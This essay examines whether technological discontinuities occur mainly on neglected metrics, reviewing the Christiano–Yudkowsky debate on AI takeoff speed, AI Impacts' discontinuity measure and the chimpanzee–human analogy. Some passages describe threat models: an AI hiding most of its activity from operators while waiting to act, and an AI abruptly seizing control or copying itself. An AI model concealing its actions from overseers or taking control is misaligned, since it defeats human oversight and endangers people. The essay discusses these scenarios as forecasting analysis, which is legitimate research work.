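# Do sudden jumps in technology occur mainly on measures nobody was optimizing?

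## The claim and the terms it depends on

A recurring argument in debates about how abruptly advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive is that technology improves smoothly on measures that many people work and pay to improve, and that sudden jumps occur mainly on measures that few people were trying to improve. If this is right, and if companies compete hard to make AI useful, then AI's usefulness should rise in steps small enough for the rest of the world to see what is coming.

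The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a deficit for years, according to Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). Shipowners wanted profitable voyages more than size. Chess programmers did want higher ratings, and the ratings of the best programs rose between 1984 and 2018 without any single advance putting them more than ten years ahead of trend, according to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of historical trends that the research group AI Impacts extended until 2020. But anyone can pick two cases that fit a claim, and testing this one requires exact terms.

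A *metric* here is any quantity that people use to track a technology, such as bridge span, cost per unit or revenue. An *optimized metric* is one that many people were spending money and effort to improve before a given advance. A *neglected metric* is one that few people were trying to improve, or that changed only as a by-product of work on other aims.

### The dispute over takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration in his book *Superintelligence*. In AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used a different test in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", where takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before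 it first doubles within a single year.

Either doubling would be far faster than current growth. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projected world growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, rates at which output doubles in 20 to 24 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Growth would therefore be very fast even in the "slow" case, where "slow" refers to how long the acceleration lasts.

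Suppose world output grew by 3%, 3%, 10% and 30% in four successive years, then doubled in the fifth. Output would have risen by only about 52% over the first four years, so this counts as a fast takeoff under the test. If growth in those four years had instead been 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, output would have more than doubled before the fifth year, and the takeoff would be slow.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, reports that he gives a fast one about a one-third chance. His main critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who went through the 2018 essay passage by passage in 2021 and then argued with Christiano about it. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay near its usual trend until an AI abruptly takes control from humans and kills them all.

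The claim about neglected metrics entered this dispute as Christiano's reply to believers in a fast takeoff, who had pointed out that the gap between chimpanzees and humans opened quickly by evolutionary standards. He argued that natural selection had not been selecting for the abilities in which humans excel. In a passage of his essay that he and Yudkowsky later argued over, he extended the point to human inventions: "features of the technology that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time". He added that usefulness is much more likely to improve steadily, because people building AI will be aiming at it.

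Much practical planning depends on who is right. In a slow takeoff, as Astral Codex Ten explains, people can test systems somewhat weaker than humans, learn from the failures and involve governments, while many competing actors shape the outcome. In a fast one, researchers must have their safety methods ready before they can try them on any comparable system, and whoever builds the first one may hold most of the power. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) similarly says that one party would arguably need a large jump on some metric to gain a decisive advantage over all others. Abruptness matters less to people who expect disaster at any speed. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If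 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the possibility of a fast takeoff as a reason to act soon but says it doesn't change the expected result.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using world output as the measure, because he thinks AI could, and probably would, bring about a point of no return well before growth speeds up. If so, people could lose the chance to influence events while the takeoff still counted as slow, or had not yet begun, by Christiano's test.

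### Measuring a jump

A *discontinuity* is a sudden advance far above the past trend. AI Impacts expresses its size in years: how long the earlier rate of progress would have needed to produce the same advance, minus the time that actually passed. For a trend that rises in a straight line, the formula is

size = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly progress − years elapsed.

In the group's example, a metric stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

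AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate above 10 years and large from 100, so this one falls just short of large. Because many historical records are sparse or noisy, a researcher also judges whether the new point clearly departs from a well-formed trend. If it does, the group calls the discontinuity *robust*. A *large robust discontinuity* is therefore one of at least 100 years that also passes this judgment. The first appearance of something does not count. For example, the first sale of a new brand of scooter raises the number of such scooters from zero, which is infinitely many years of progress but of no interest. Catching up does not count either. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, if a metric stands still for a century and then makes exactly the century's expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero.

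The size of the discontinuity depends on the shape the researcher gives the old trend, and far more on the old rate. If the metric had been growing by a constant third of one percent a year, the same step from 600 to 800 would represent about 86 years of progress, a discontinuity of about 81 years. If it had been rising by 20 units a year, the step would represent ten years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 5 years, which is too small for AI Impacts to record.

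A metric that nobody works on will often have a nearly flat trend, so even a modest improvement can equal many years of progress at the earlier rate. Some of the tendency for jumps to appear on neglected metrics could therefore result from measuring jumps in years. A defender of the claim can reply that sustained effort produces steep trends, and that an advance is less of a shock where people are used to large ones. That seems fair, but a count of discontinuities measured in years still cannot show whether neglected metrics also move in larger absolute steps.

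A jump also differs from a *change in growth rate*, which is a lasting change in the slope of a trend. Suppose the metric, again at 600, starts to rise by 20 units a year instead of 2. With yearly data, the first new point is 620, which is ten years of progress in one year. That is a discontinuity of 9 years, below the threshold. The second point gives a discontinuity of about the same size, and from the third point AI Impacts normally treats the faster pace as a new trend, so it records no jump. But if the data points were five years apart, the metric would go from 600 to 700 in one step, and the same history would produce a 45-year discontinuity.

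In real data, discontinuities and sharp changes in the rate of progress often occur together. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, though Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Christiano's position allows for such changes in rate. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano described output as the sum of a human contribution and a faster-growing machine contribution. Around the point where the machine contribution catches up, total output starts to climb noticeably more steeply, though neither contribution jumps. Progress that is steady in this sense can still be alarming. Christiano's test also depends on growth rates. In the invented fast takeoff above, growth roughly tripled from one year to the next, but a graph of output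 with enough points would show a steep curve without a break.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that jumps happen on neglected metrics may mean any of three things:

- (a) Jumps are rarer on optimized metrics: a given optimized metric is less likely to jump than a given neglected one.
- (b) Most jumps fall on neglected metrics.
- (c) AI's usefulness will therefore rise smoothly.

Version (a) compares rates, while version (b) compares totals, which depend on how many metrics of each kind exist. The counts in this table are invented.

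| Invented case | Kind of metric | Number of metrics | Number that jumped | Share that jumped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many neglected metrics | Optimized | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Many neglected metrics | Neglected | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Few neglected metrics | Optimized | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Few neglected metrics | Neglected | 20 | 5 | 25% |

When there are many neglected metrics, 40 of the 44 jumps fall on them, even though an optimized metric is twice as likely to jump as a neglected one. Version (b) is therefore true in this case and version (a) is false. When neglected metrics are scarce, version (a) is true and version (b) is false, because optimized metrics are less likely to jump but still account for 20 of the 25 jumps.

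The world resembles the case with many neglected metrics, because there is no limit to the quantities one could track. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists eight possible metrics, from the cotton ginned per minute in a perfect laboratory to the number of injured workers, and notes that even these need further specification. It deliberately excludes metrics "very far from anyone's concern", such as the number of live fish in Times Square. Including enough metrics like that could make version (b) true simply by lengthening the list. Version (a) is the one that could help a forecaster with AI, and testing it requires counting the metrics that did not jump as well as those that did.

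Version (c) would not follow even if version (a) were well supported, because a lower rate of jumps still allows some, and AI is a single case that could be one of them. Version (c) also requires that usefulness be an optimized metric at the time that matters, with heavy spending already behind it. Christiano treats this as a separate prediction. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed both the claim that people can more easily improve things on which they have spent little and the prediction that people will be spending enormous sums on every relevant technology by the time AI is close to transforming the world. Someone could accept the first and doubt the second. The smooth growth of useful AI would also be poor evidence about a *strategically decisive ability*, one that could give its holder a commanding advantage over rivals or governments, if that ability earned little money and attracted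 little measurement, as it might.

### Judging effort before the jump

All three versions of the claim depend on sorting metrics by how hard people were trying to improve them, and this sorting is easy to abuse. After a metric jumps, a defender of the claim can point out that people could have been trying harder and classify the metric as "neglected". If defenders do this for every jump, no jump can count against the claim.

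A footnote in AI Impacts' discussion of AGI comes close to this claim. It sets aside metrics "that nobody is trying to perform well on". Its example is the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might shoot up if one rich person took an interest. This is a sensible way to keep silly examples out of a survey. But the footnote adds that the metric would not have been discontinuous if anybody had cared about the number of unicorns, which assumes what the historical record is supposed to test.

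The argument over computer Go had the same difficulty. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, as a break in the trend. Christiano replied that such leaps happen when the best results pass from an individual programmer to a large laboratory, and mentioned that one person had written most of Zen, an earlier program. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano kept ruling awkward cases out of the comparison throughout "Takeoff speeds". Christiano's explanation of Go is a good one if records from before AlphaGo show that few people were working on the problem with little money, but inferring the low effort from the jump itself would make the explanation circular.

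The remedy is to judge effort as it stood before the jump, without considering how the metric changed afterward. This means checking how much money people were spending, how many people were working, and how directly they were aiming at the metric. Directness is the easiest to overlook. Aircraft makers spend heavily on new airliners, but largely to cut the cost of carrying each passenger, so their budgets are weak evidence of effort to raise top speed. The relevant effort is the effort that produced the old trend. A single project that breaks the record with a vast budget helps to explain the jump, but its budget does not show that the metric was receiving much effort beforehand.

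The metric also has to be chosen in advance, for the same reason. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky argues that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once somebody knows what to graph, even though the measures people cared about at the time jumped. The article imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Someone who later plotted IQ on a logarithmic scale would see a straight line and might conclude that nothing abrupt had happened.

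Few historical studies have recorded effort in this way. AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how closely each one approximated the purpose of the work. This is related to effort but doesn't measure it, because people can spend heavily on a secondary feature or do almost no work on an important problem. Grace listed the direct question, whether trends see fewer discontinuities when more effort goes more directly into raising them, among those the survey left open.

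## Why effort could smooth progress, and when it would not

There are at least four reasons to expect discontinuities to become rarer as people put more effort into improving a metric. Each holds only under certain conditions, and much of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is about whether AI will meet them.

### Averaging over many projects

Suppose all progress on a metric comes from one project, which has a 10% chance each year of a breakthrough that raises the metric by 1.0. The metric is logarithmic, so each gain of 1.0 multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. The metric rises by 0.1 a year on average, but it typically stays flat for nine years out of ten and makes ten years' worth of average progress in the other.

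If 100 independent projects each have a 10% chance each year of a gain worth 0.01, the average is still 0.1 a year. But making ten years' progress in one year now requires all 100 projects to succeed, which has a probability of 1 in 10^100. Even two years' progress in one year, which takes 20 successes, happens about once in 500 years.

This smoothness depends on the gains being small. If each of the 100 projects instead had a 0.1% chance of a gain worth 1.0, the average would again be 0.1 a year, but a leap worth ten or more years of progress would come in about 9.5% of years, nearly as often as with a single project. With 10,000 such projects, each breakthrough would be just as large, but the field would average ten a year, so each would amount to about five weeks of normal progress.

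The smoothing also depends on the projects being independent. If all 100 need the same missing part, such as a cheaper chip, they will tend to succeed together, and the total will behave as if there were only one project.

Yudkowsky accepts the averaging argument for world output. In a later discussion with Christiano and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he described world output as the sum of more little things than almost anything else, with so many stages of production that a jump in one component hardly moves the total. He therefore expects AI to have little effect on world output until it can bypass the economy altogether. Yudkowsky said the open question is whether AGI will resemble a single innovation or a performance metric for a whole industry, and Christiano agreed that this was where they differed. Christiano thinks innovations start small and come to resemble industries as they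 grow. He argued that deep learning (the training of large neural networks, the basis of current AI) had already reached that stage, because new ideas increasingly gave about as much improvement as a modest increase in the size of the model.

### Easy gains already taken

In many fields, each doubling of spending buys roughly the same improvement, so progress follows the logarithm of spending. Raising a budget from $1 million to $64 million doubles it six times. If the budget had been doubling every two years, a newcomer with $64 million could deliver twelve years of progress as fast as it could put the money to use. The same six doublings in a field that already spends $100 billion would take $6.4 trillion.

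Anyone with a large budget can therefore cause a sudden jump on a neglected metric. In the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky described an AI system that works only after somebody tells its builders about a particular training trick. Christiano replied that this happens to individual projects all the time but not to the best system in the world, because the leading teams have already made the easy improvements.

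The argument requires a field to be near the limit of what it can spend and to have got there gradually. Christiano said it would be weakened if people went from spending $100 billion on research in all of history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. The historical total would grow elevenfold, or about three and a half doublings. If it had been doubling every two years, that would be roughly seven years' progress in one. In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected the sums to reach trillions before AI transformed the world. A rise that large can be smooth or abrupt, so high spending at the end is not enough for the argument to hold.

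In a discussion that followed with the AI researcher Richard Ngo and colleagues, Christiano said the argument rests on two beliefs, that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work and that more people work on a problem when the returns are larger. Christiano thought the second held slightly less reliably than the first. Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but thought that this might mean 20 or 200 people, and that core research teams often do not scale well past 50. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's conclusion also requires assuming that the work costs something like $100 billion, that several parties will invest $10 billion first, and that $10 billion already buys much of the benefit.

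### Earlier and worse versions

The argument for that last assumption is that if a system is worth a fortune, a weaker version was probably worth building sooner. Christiano argues that if somebody can raise a given sum to train an AGI able to take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform the world, and collecting enormous profits in the meantime. Competition for those early profits would break one large step into several smaller ones.

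New approaches should also arrive gradually if people adopt them while they are still worse than the old ones. Suppose an established technology scores 100 and improves by 20% a year, while a newcomer scores 5 and doubles every year. The newcomer takes the lead in the sixth year, by 320 to 299. The best available score then starts doubling annually, which is a sharp change in growth rate, but anyone who had plotted both curves would have seen it coming years ahead. If the newcomer's developers instead work in secret until the eighth year, they will reveal a score of 1,280 against 430, a jump equal to about six years of progress at the old rate. Christiano expects new approaches to enter use early. For AI coding tools, Christiano expected usefulness to improve steadily, with the size of the visible steps depending on when companies released new versions.

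Effort can smooth progress only if value declines gradually as quality declines. Somebody will build a system with half the ability if it earns half the money, but nobody will if it earns nothing, and then the first version to earn anything may earn a great deal. Yudkowsky considered a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations almost worthless economically, and argued that cutting vaccine design from a day to an hour achieves little when approval takes most of the time. Yudkowsky thinks regulation holds back so much of the economy, from aircraft to housing, that moderately clever AI would have few places to earn large sums. Christiano replied that many industries could still absorb better technology, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, and thought it improbable that every country would refuse it.

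Effort smooths progress only if builders are also willing to use the weaker versions of a technology. Christiano concedes that an abrupt takeoff is very likely if people cannot or will not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do, and then one day start doing so. The AI's abilities would have built up unused, and their effects would arrive all at once.

### Choosing among designs

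The last argument explains why a technology's features might jump while its value does not. Suppose engineers can choose between two designs. Design A has a size of 1 and a value of 10 + *t*, where *t* is time in years. Design B has a size of 5 and a value of 8 + 2*t*. The engineers care only about value, so they always build the more valuable design.

| *t* | Value of A | Value of B | Best value | Size of the best design |
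|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 or 5 |
| 3 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 5 |

At *t* = 2 the two designs are equally good, and immediately afterward B is better, so size jumps from 1 to 5. Value continues smoothly through 12 but then rises twice as fast. In AI Impacts' terms, the jump in size is a discontinuity of infinitely many years, because size had not been changing. Between *t* = 2 and *t* = 3, value rises by as much as it would have in two years at the earlier rate, which is a discontinuity of one year.

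This is a simple case of Berge's maximum theorem, which economists use. Suppose that value depends continuously on the design and on outside conditions, such as the price of fuel. Suppose also that the set of available designs changes continuously with those conditions and is compact (roughly, bounded and including its own limits). Then the best achievable value changes continuously as conditions change, although the best design may jump. Christiano made the point about unoptimized features without mathematics. The link to the theorem is a reconstruction, and it shows how much we have to assume for the argument to hold.

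The main assumption is that nobody discovers a new design. Suppose that at *t* = 3 an engineer thinks of design C, with a value of 30 + *t*. The best value is now 33, whereas the known designs would have given 14. It has risen by 21 units since *t* = 2, which would have taken 21 years at the original rate of 1 unit a year. The discontinuity is therefore 20 years, and it occurs on the metric that the engineers were optimizing. The theorem covers changes in conditions among known designs and gives no reason to expect inventions to be small, so for inventions a defender of the claim has to rely on the arguments about exhausted gains and earlier versions.

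### Thresholds and cliffs

A small, steady change in a cause can also have an abrupt effect if it crosses a threshold. Yudkowsky uses the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation, so one neutron becomes *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. With *k* = 0.999, the population falls to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. With *k* = 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Even if *k* rose in tiny, regular steps, the outcome would change abruptly as *k* passed 1. Yudkowsky applies this to AI that improves AI. The process dies out if each improvement enables slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, and feeds itself if each enables slightly more.

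The physics partly supports Christiano, though. If an outside source keeps supplying neutrons, the population below the threshold settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times what the source alone would provide. That factor is 2 at *k* = 0.5, 10 at *k* = 0.9 and 1,000 at *k* = 0.999. If human researchers are the outside source, AI would already have doubled the pace of research at *k* = 0.5, well before it could sustain research without them. Observers would get a warning, but its length would depend on how fast *k* was rising. Yudkowsky thinks the stage at which AI is only mediocre at improving itself might last a month, or an hour.

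Christiano argued that an AI that improves AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, at which point its abilities might take a year to double. He sees no reason for it to overtake them only once its abilities could double in ten seconds. In his picture, AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, does so again six months later, and again three months after that. If the first of these doublings takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long, all of them together take less than 24 months, which is still smooth progress in his sense.

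The essay *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) distinguishes a true step from a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. On a slope, intermediate systems exist, and developers who are watching a dangerous ability grow can slow down or stop. One objection in the discussion below the essay is that a hypothetical algorithm could progress continuously from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours, and the intermediate stages might be of no use to anybody. The reply is that developers with fast enough oversight could still halt the training partway, and that whoever had such an algorithm would probably have had impressive fast-learning systems before it. However, halting the training depends on developers being careful, which continuity does not guarantee.

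Some thresholds come from a technology's surroundings. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It has a reason to behave well and wait, whereas an AI that is sure it can hide everything has a reason to act. A small increase in ability could therefore change the AI's behavior completely, so the operators may never see a mild version of the bad outcome.

Yudkowsky accuses Christiano of assuming that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the effect. No earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and no cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. These examples show that counting shared components is a poor way to predict impact, but they are weaker evidence of jumps in value. Amazon began as an online bookshop and Bitcoin as a hobbyists' experiment,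 and both took years to become large, so their own early versions were the weaker precursors. Christiano has no strong view about shared components. He argues that before any system able to end the world, there will have been earlier systems that could do practically the same thing, only more slowly.

Yudkowsky's criticisms do not show that effort makes progress less smooth, but *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a response to Christiano's 2018 essay, argues that it might. The response describes progress as movement across a landscape in which height represents performance. Common optimization methods search nearby and move in whichever direction improves performance most. Because they follow the steepest slopes, they should reach cliffs sooner than a search that wanders at random or pursues some other goal.

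Suppose, for example, that ten changes are available, one worth 50 and nine worth 1 each. A search that always takes the best remaining change makes the large gain at its first step, while one that picks at random makes it, on average, between the fifth and sixth steps. Direct effort therefore brings the jump forward and leaves smooth progress after it. If technologies develop this way, jumps on optimized metrics should cluster soon after serious effort begins, which fits Christiano's view of crowded fields fairly well. But this only works if the search can detect the large gain. If no smaller improvements lead toward it, a team that finds it by luck or insight could still do so late, after decades of small improvements. The essay adds that AI researchers mostly optimize narrow stand-ins for intelligence because they have no measure of intelligence itself.

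### Valuable paths that investors miss

A large gain could still be within reach if nobody has looked in the right place. The investor Peter Thiel uses the word "secrets" for truths that people could discover but that few yet know. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano's essay describes an AI industry without secrets, in which everyone knows which path leads to AGI and how much each stretch of it will earn, and investors have paid for each stretch as soon as it became profitable. If there is a secret, somebody could spend $1 billion on the decisive path before anyone else has spent $100 million.

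Yudkowsky can imagine a world without secrets but thinks the real world is unlike it. When Covid-19 arrived, nobody had factories ready to make vaccines, although anyone could have predicted that fast vaccines would be valuable in a pandemic. He thinks major advances very often come from places where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". He accepts that AGI might be developed during a gold rush, with dozens of competitors making small improvements, but objects to treating this as the default.

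Christiano argues that the more people have searched an area, the more work it should take to do much better there, even though inventors can know things that others don't. On this view, small ideas rarely have big effects without much further development, and people overlook secrets largely because the secrets are not worth much at first, as with the Wright brothers' airplane. As a rough test, Christiano suggested that it is surprising when research produces something worth far more than it cost, but would accept even a tenfold return in a case someone had picked because it worked.

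Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thinks this relies too much on economics. In an exchange with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he pointed out that whether any algorithm can reason like a human scientist on modest hardware is a fact about the physical world. Even a perfectly efficient market can act only on what people have discovered.

The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah defended the use of history anyway. If, hypothetically, 1 technology in 20 has had some immediate, outsized effect, Shah would start from about 5% for a new technology, even without knowing why such effects are rare, and adjust for anything special about the case. Physics as unfamiliar as that behind nuclear weapons would justify a large adjustment, but Shah saw nothing comparable in AI. Bensinger replied that a customer in a bookshop shouldn't judge the chance of finding a book by the share of all shops that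 sell books. Bensinger argued that general intelligence has already transformed the world once, through humans, so the record of steam engines and telescopes has little relevance. AI Impacts is closer to Shah. It finds no argument convincing enough to put the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above the very low base rate for all technologies, but regards the question as open.

I would not expect theory to settle this, but the two positions are less opposed than they sound.

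Bensinger's point is about what there is to find, while Christiano's is about how likely it is that a large, easy gain remains undiscovered after many people have searched for a long time. A long search lowers that probability only for the kinds of ideas people have been trying.

### Where a crowded field ends

Christiano's argument therefore depends on what counts as one field. Yudkowsky asked whether a world-ending AI could come from a "weird outskirt" of a class of technologies that was already earning trillions of dollars. Even with many people working on the class as a whole, few would be working on the outskirt, so a modest investment there could produce a leap. They also disagreed about which field Go belonged to. Yudkowsky noted that companies were already investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared. Christiano answered in the exchange with Cotra that spending on software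 in general can't be used to predict progress in Go, which had attracted extremely little investment.

But almost any field can be made to look empty in the same way, by defining it narrowly. A start-up that overtakes a large industry can be described as the only company working on its particular approach. If the definition can be as narrow as we like, every inventor works in an empty field and no evidence could refute the claim. A broad enough definition makes every field crowded, so the first surprising program would refute it.

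Christiano defends the case for smooth progress in AI by arguing that the field's neglected areas are not very separate from the ones people already work on. He expects that a technique that helped with general problem-solving would also help with the many things people already do with machine learning, because "it's all the same stuff". Investors would then have reason to develop it early, and it would improve in public view. This claim about how AI works could be false. Yudkowsky suggested that the decisive technology might at first do little for existing tasks and improve much faster on some less popular ones.

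For testing the claim against history, the definition of an optimized metric means that the field consists of everyone who was trying to improve the metric, whatever their method. If many companies are competing to make a product cheaper and a small team suddenly halves the cost with a method nobody else had tried, the jump still counts against the claim.

This rule makes the claim testable but weakens the theory behind it. Money spent on an old method uses up that method's easy gains but may leave those of a new one untouched. A metric can therefore be heavily optimized while the approach that will eventually transform it is almost unexplored. How often that happens depends on how often new methods start out better than the old ones rather than starting out worse and catching up, which is an empirical question.

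## Natural selection in chimpanzees, humans and bacteria

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and a human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet chimpanzees make only simple tools, while humans build nuclear power stations and make decisions on which the survival of chimpanzees depends. This gap opened abruptly by evolutionary standards. Believers in a fast takeoff warn that a modest change in AI might transform its power over the world as a modest change in brains transformed ours, because developers can make AI systems several times larger in far less time.

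Whether the human case contradicts the claim about neglected metrics depends on which traits natural selection was acting on before the gap opened. Selection has no aims and spends no money, but it is fair to treat a trait as optimized if it helps animals leave more surviving offspring, and as neglected if it has little effect on how many they leave.

### What selection was acting on

Christiano argued in 2018 that evolution had largely not selected for the abilities behind science and technology. A chimpanzee's reproductive success hardly depends on inventing things or adding to what earlier generations knew, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. The traits that help a chimpanzee must overlap somewhat with those that help a scientist, or humans would never have evolved. But Christiano thinks the overlap is small enough that simple changes to a chimpanzee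 might make it much better at technology or culture.

Christiano gives two reasons why selection did not favor intelligence all along, even though it turned out to be very useful for reproduction. First, selection cannot favor a skill today for benefits that will only reach an animal's distant descendants. Second, the benefits of shared knowledge go mostly to the group, while selection acts on individuals, who gain very little by teaching the next generation.

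A species can gain enormous power while the number of surviving children per family stays close to what is needed to replace the parents. If there were roughly 5 million people 10,000 years ago and 8 billion today, the population grew 1,600-fold, but over 400 generations of 25 years that averages less than 2% per generation. The growth was very uneven, with most of it in the last few centuries.

Christiano adds that selection pressures shift. As an animal and its surroundings change, a skill that brought no benefit can quickly become very useful, and selection then begins to favor it. He expects no similar shift in AI research, where the field as a whole aims at usefulness throughout, but he allows that such shifts often happen while a single system is training.

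If all this is right, the human case is weak evidence that AI will progress abruptly and no evidence that it will progress smoothly. Christiano also argued that there is a limit to how much anyone should learn from it. Suppose we start with a 10% probability that intelligence is inherently abrupt, so that a leap was bound to happen whatever selection favored. Suppose also that, if it isn't, selection's neglect of technology had a 50% chance of producing the same leap. Observing the leap then doubles the odds of inherent abruptness from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. If this neglect had only a 10% chance of producing the leap, the odds would rise tenfold, to a probability of about 53%. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that theories which explain away a few awkward facts often deserve low prior probabilities, which would favor the higher figure.

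### What the human case still shows

Yudkowsky accepts that selection did not favor general ability in chimpanzees or humans, and that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for that ability. But he argues that human evolution still shows what designs are possible. Selection for chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans produced brains that could later handle chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. Selection had time to add only a limited number of genes, so he concludes that a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to make many subjects learnable at once, whatever selection was favoring at the time.

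This much seems right, and it means nobody can rule out a similar step in AI by arguing that intelligence must be built one subject at a time. But it doesn't show how people would find such a design, or whether they would find useful, less general ones first. Yudkowsky also argues that the way the underlying machinery of thought works, rather than selection neglecting generality, explains why no species had 95% of human generality and a tenth of human impact. We can't tell from a single lineage which explanation is right. *Homo erectus*, which Yudkowsky calls a slightly worse human, never came close to industry, but selection wasn't favoring industry in *Homo erectus* either.

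Developers train current neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky conceded that this method goes somewhat further along the path Christiano describes, but only for systems like GPT-3, an OpenAI language model built by stacking many similar layers. GPT-3 handled a wide variety of text problems while being, in his view, less deeply general than a chimpanzee. He thought MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, was different.

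In a later exchange, the two argued about whether investors would have backed early humans. Yudkowsky pointed out that a little general intelligence competes badly with a specialized body. A thousand years ago, humans could not travel as fast as a cheetah runs. An investor who cared about speed would have improved the cheetah's muscles and tendons and ignored humans until very late. Similarly, investors could fund profitable, specialized AI and neglect a more general kind.

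Christiano answered that we should track the ability to design better runners, which comes long before the ability to outrun a cheetah. An AI that makes a mediocre robot could still help engineers design robots, or help researchers improve AI, so investors would have reason to fund it years before it could take over the world. Natural selection had no equivalent, since half-intelligent apes could not improve how selection worked. This is a real difference if mediocre AI does help with research. Christiano conceded that the human case looks more like Yudkowsky's picture of AI than his own in one respect, because humans took nearly everything and their nearest competitors were tens of millions of years behind.

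Other critics deny that the leap could happen again. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the gap in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans is a step from zero to one, which cannot be repeated. The first difference Vinding lists is symbolic language. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the idea that AI training will produce an inner process that improves far faster than the training itself, the way human culture outpaced genetic evolution. Pope argues that genes passed on almost nothing of what each generation had learned, that culture let people keep this knowledge, and that AI training has no comparable loss to repair.

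These replies weaken the comparison, because an AI trained on human writing starts with the products of language and culture. But an AI might still cross a threshold that humans never crossed. Yudkowsky's candidate is the point at which an AI can read its own code, copy itself and experiment on the copies.

### Would developers overlook as much?

Even if natural selection missed something simple, AI developers might miss things too. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo gave a 50% probability that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only a 30% probability that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AI systems.

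Ngo considered three reasons why other species lack advanced culture. He gave a 45% probability to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that selection did not directly favor culture. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, and the listener has to trust the speaker, so one animal with a new talent for language may gain nothing. But Ngo noted that many kinds of altruism have evolved despite similar obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives. He gave a 15% probability to the possibility that culture is too complex for animals without near-human abilities in other areas.

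The remaining 40% went to the possibility that culture is not very useful until an animal's other skills are nearly human. Ngo cited experiments by Lewis and Laland on how accurately individuals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill will pass through an average of 1/(1 − *p*) individuals, counting its inventor. That is 10 individuals at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. Steady improvements in memory or attention would then make culture useful at an accelerating rate, even if selection had favored culture from the start. In that case Christiano's explanation would be at best incomplete.

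Ngo's low figure for AI developers is based partly on history. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple neural networks, researchers dismissed neural networks in general for years. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees. A later insight may also have a larger effect, because researchers can apply it with much more computing power.

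His other reason is that AI developers choose a training task and leave the details to the training process. If usefulness is hard to measure, they may train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the resulting skills carry over, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Developers would then want usefulness but train for something else, much as selection for reproduction eventually produced scientists. In support of Christiano, Ngo also said that an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, whereas an incomplete AI can still earn money because people can do the parts of a job that it can't.

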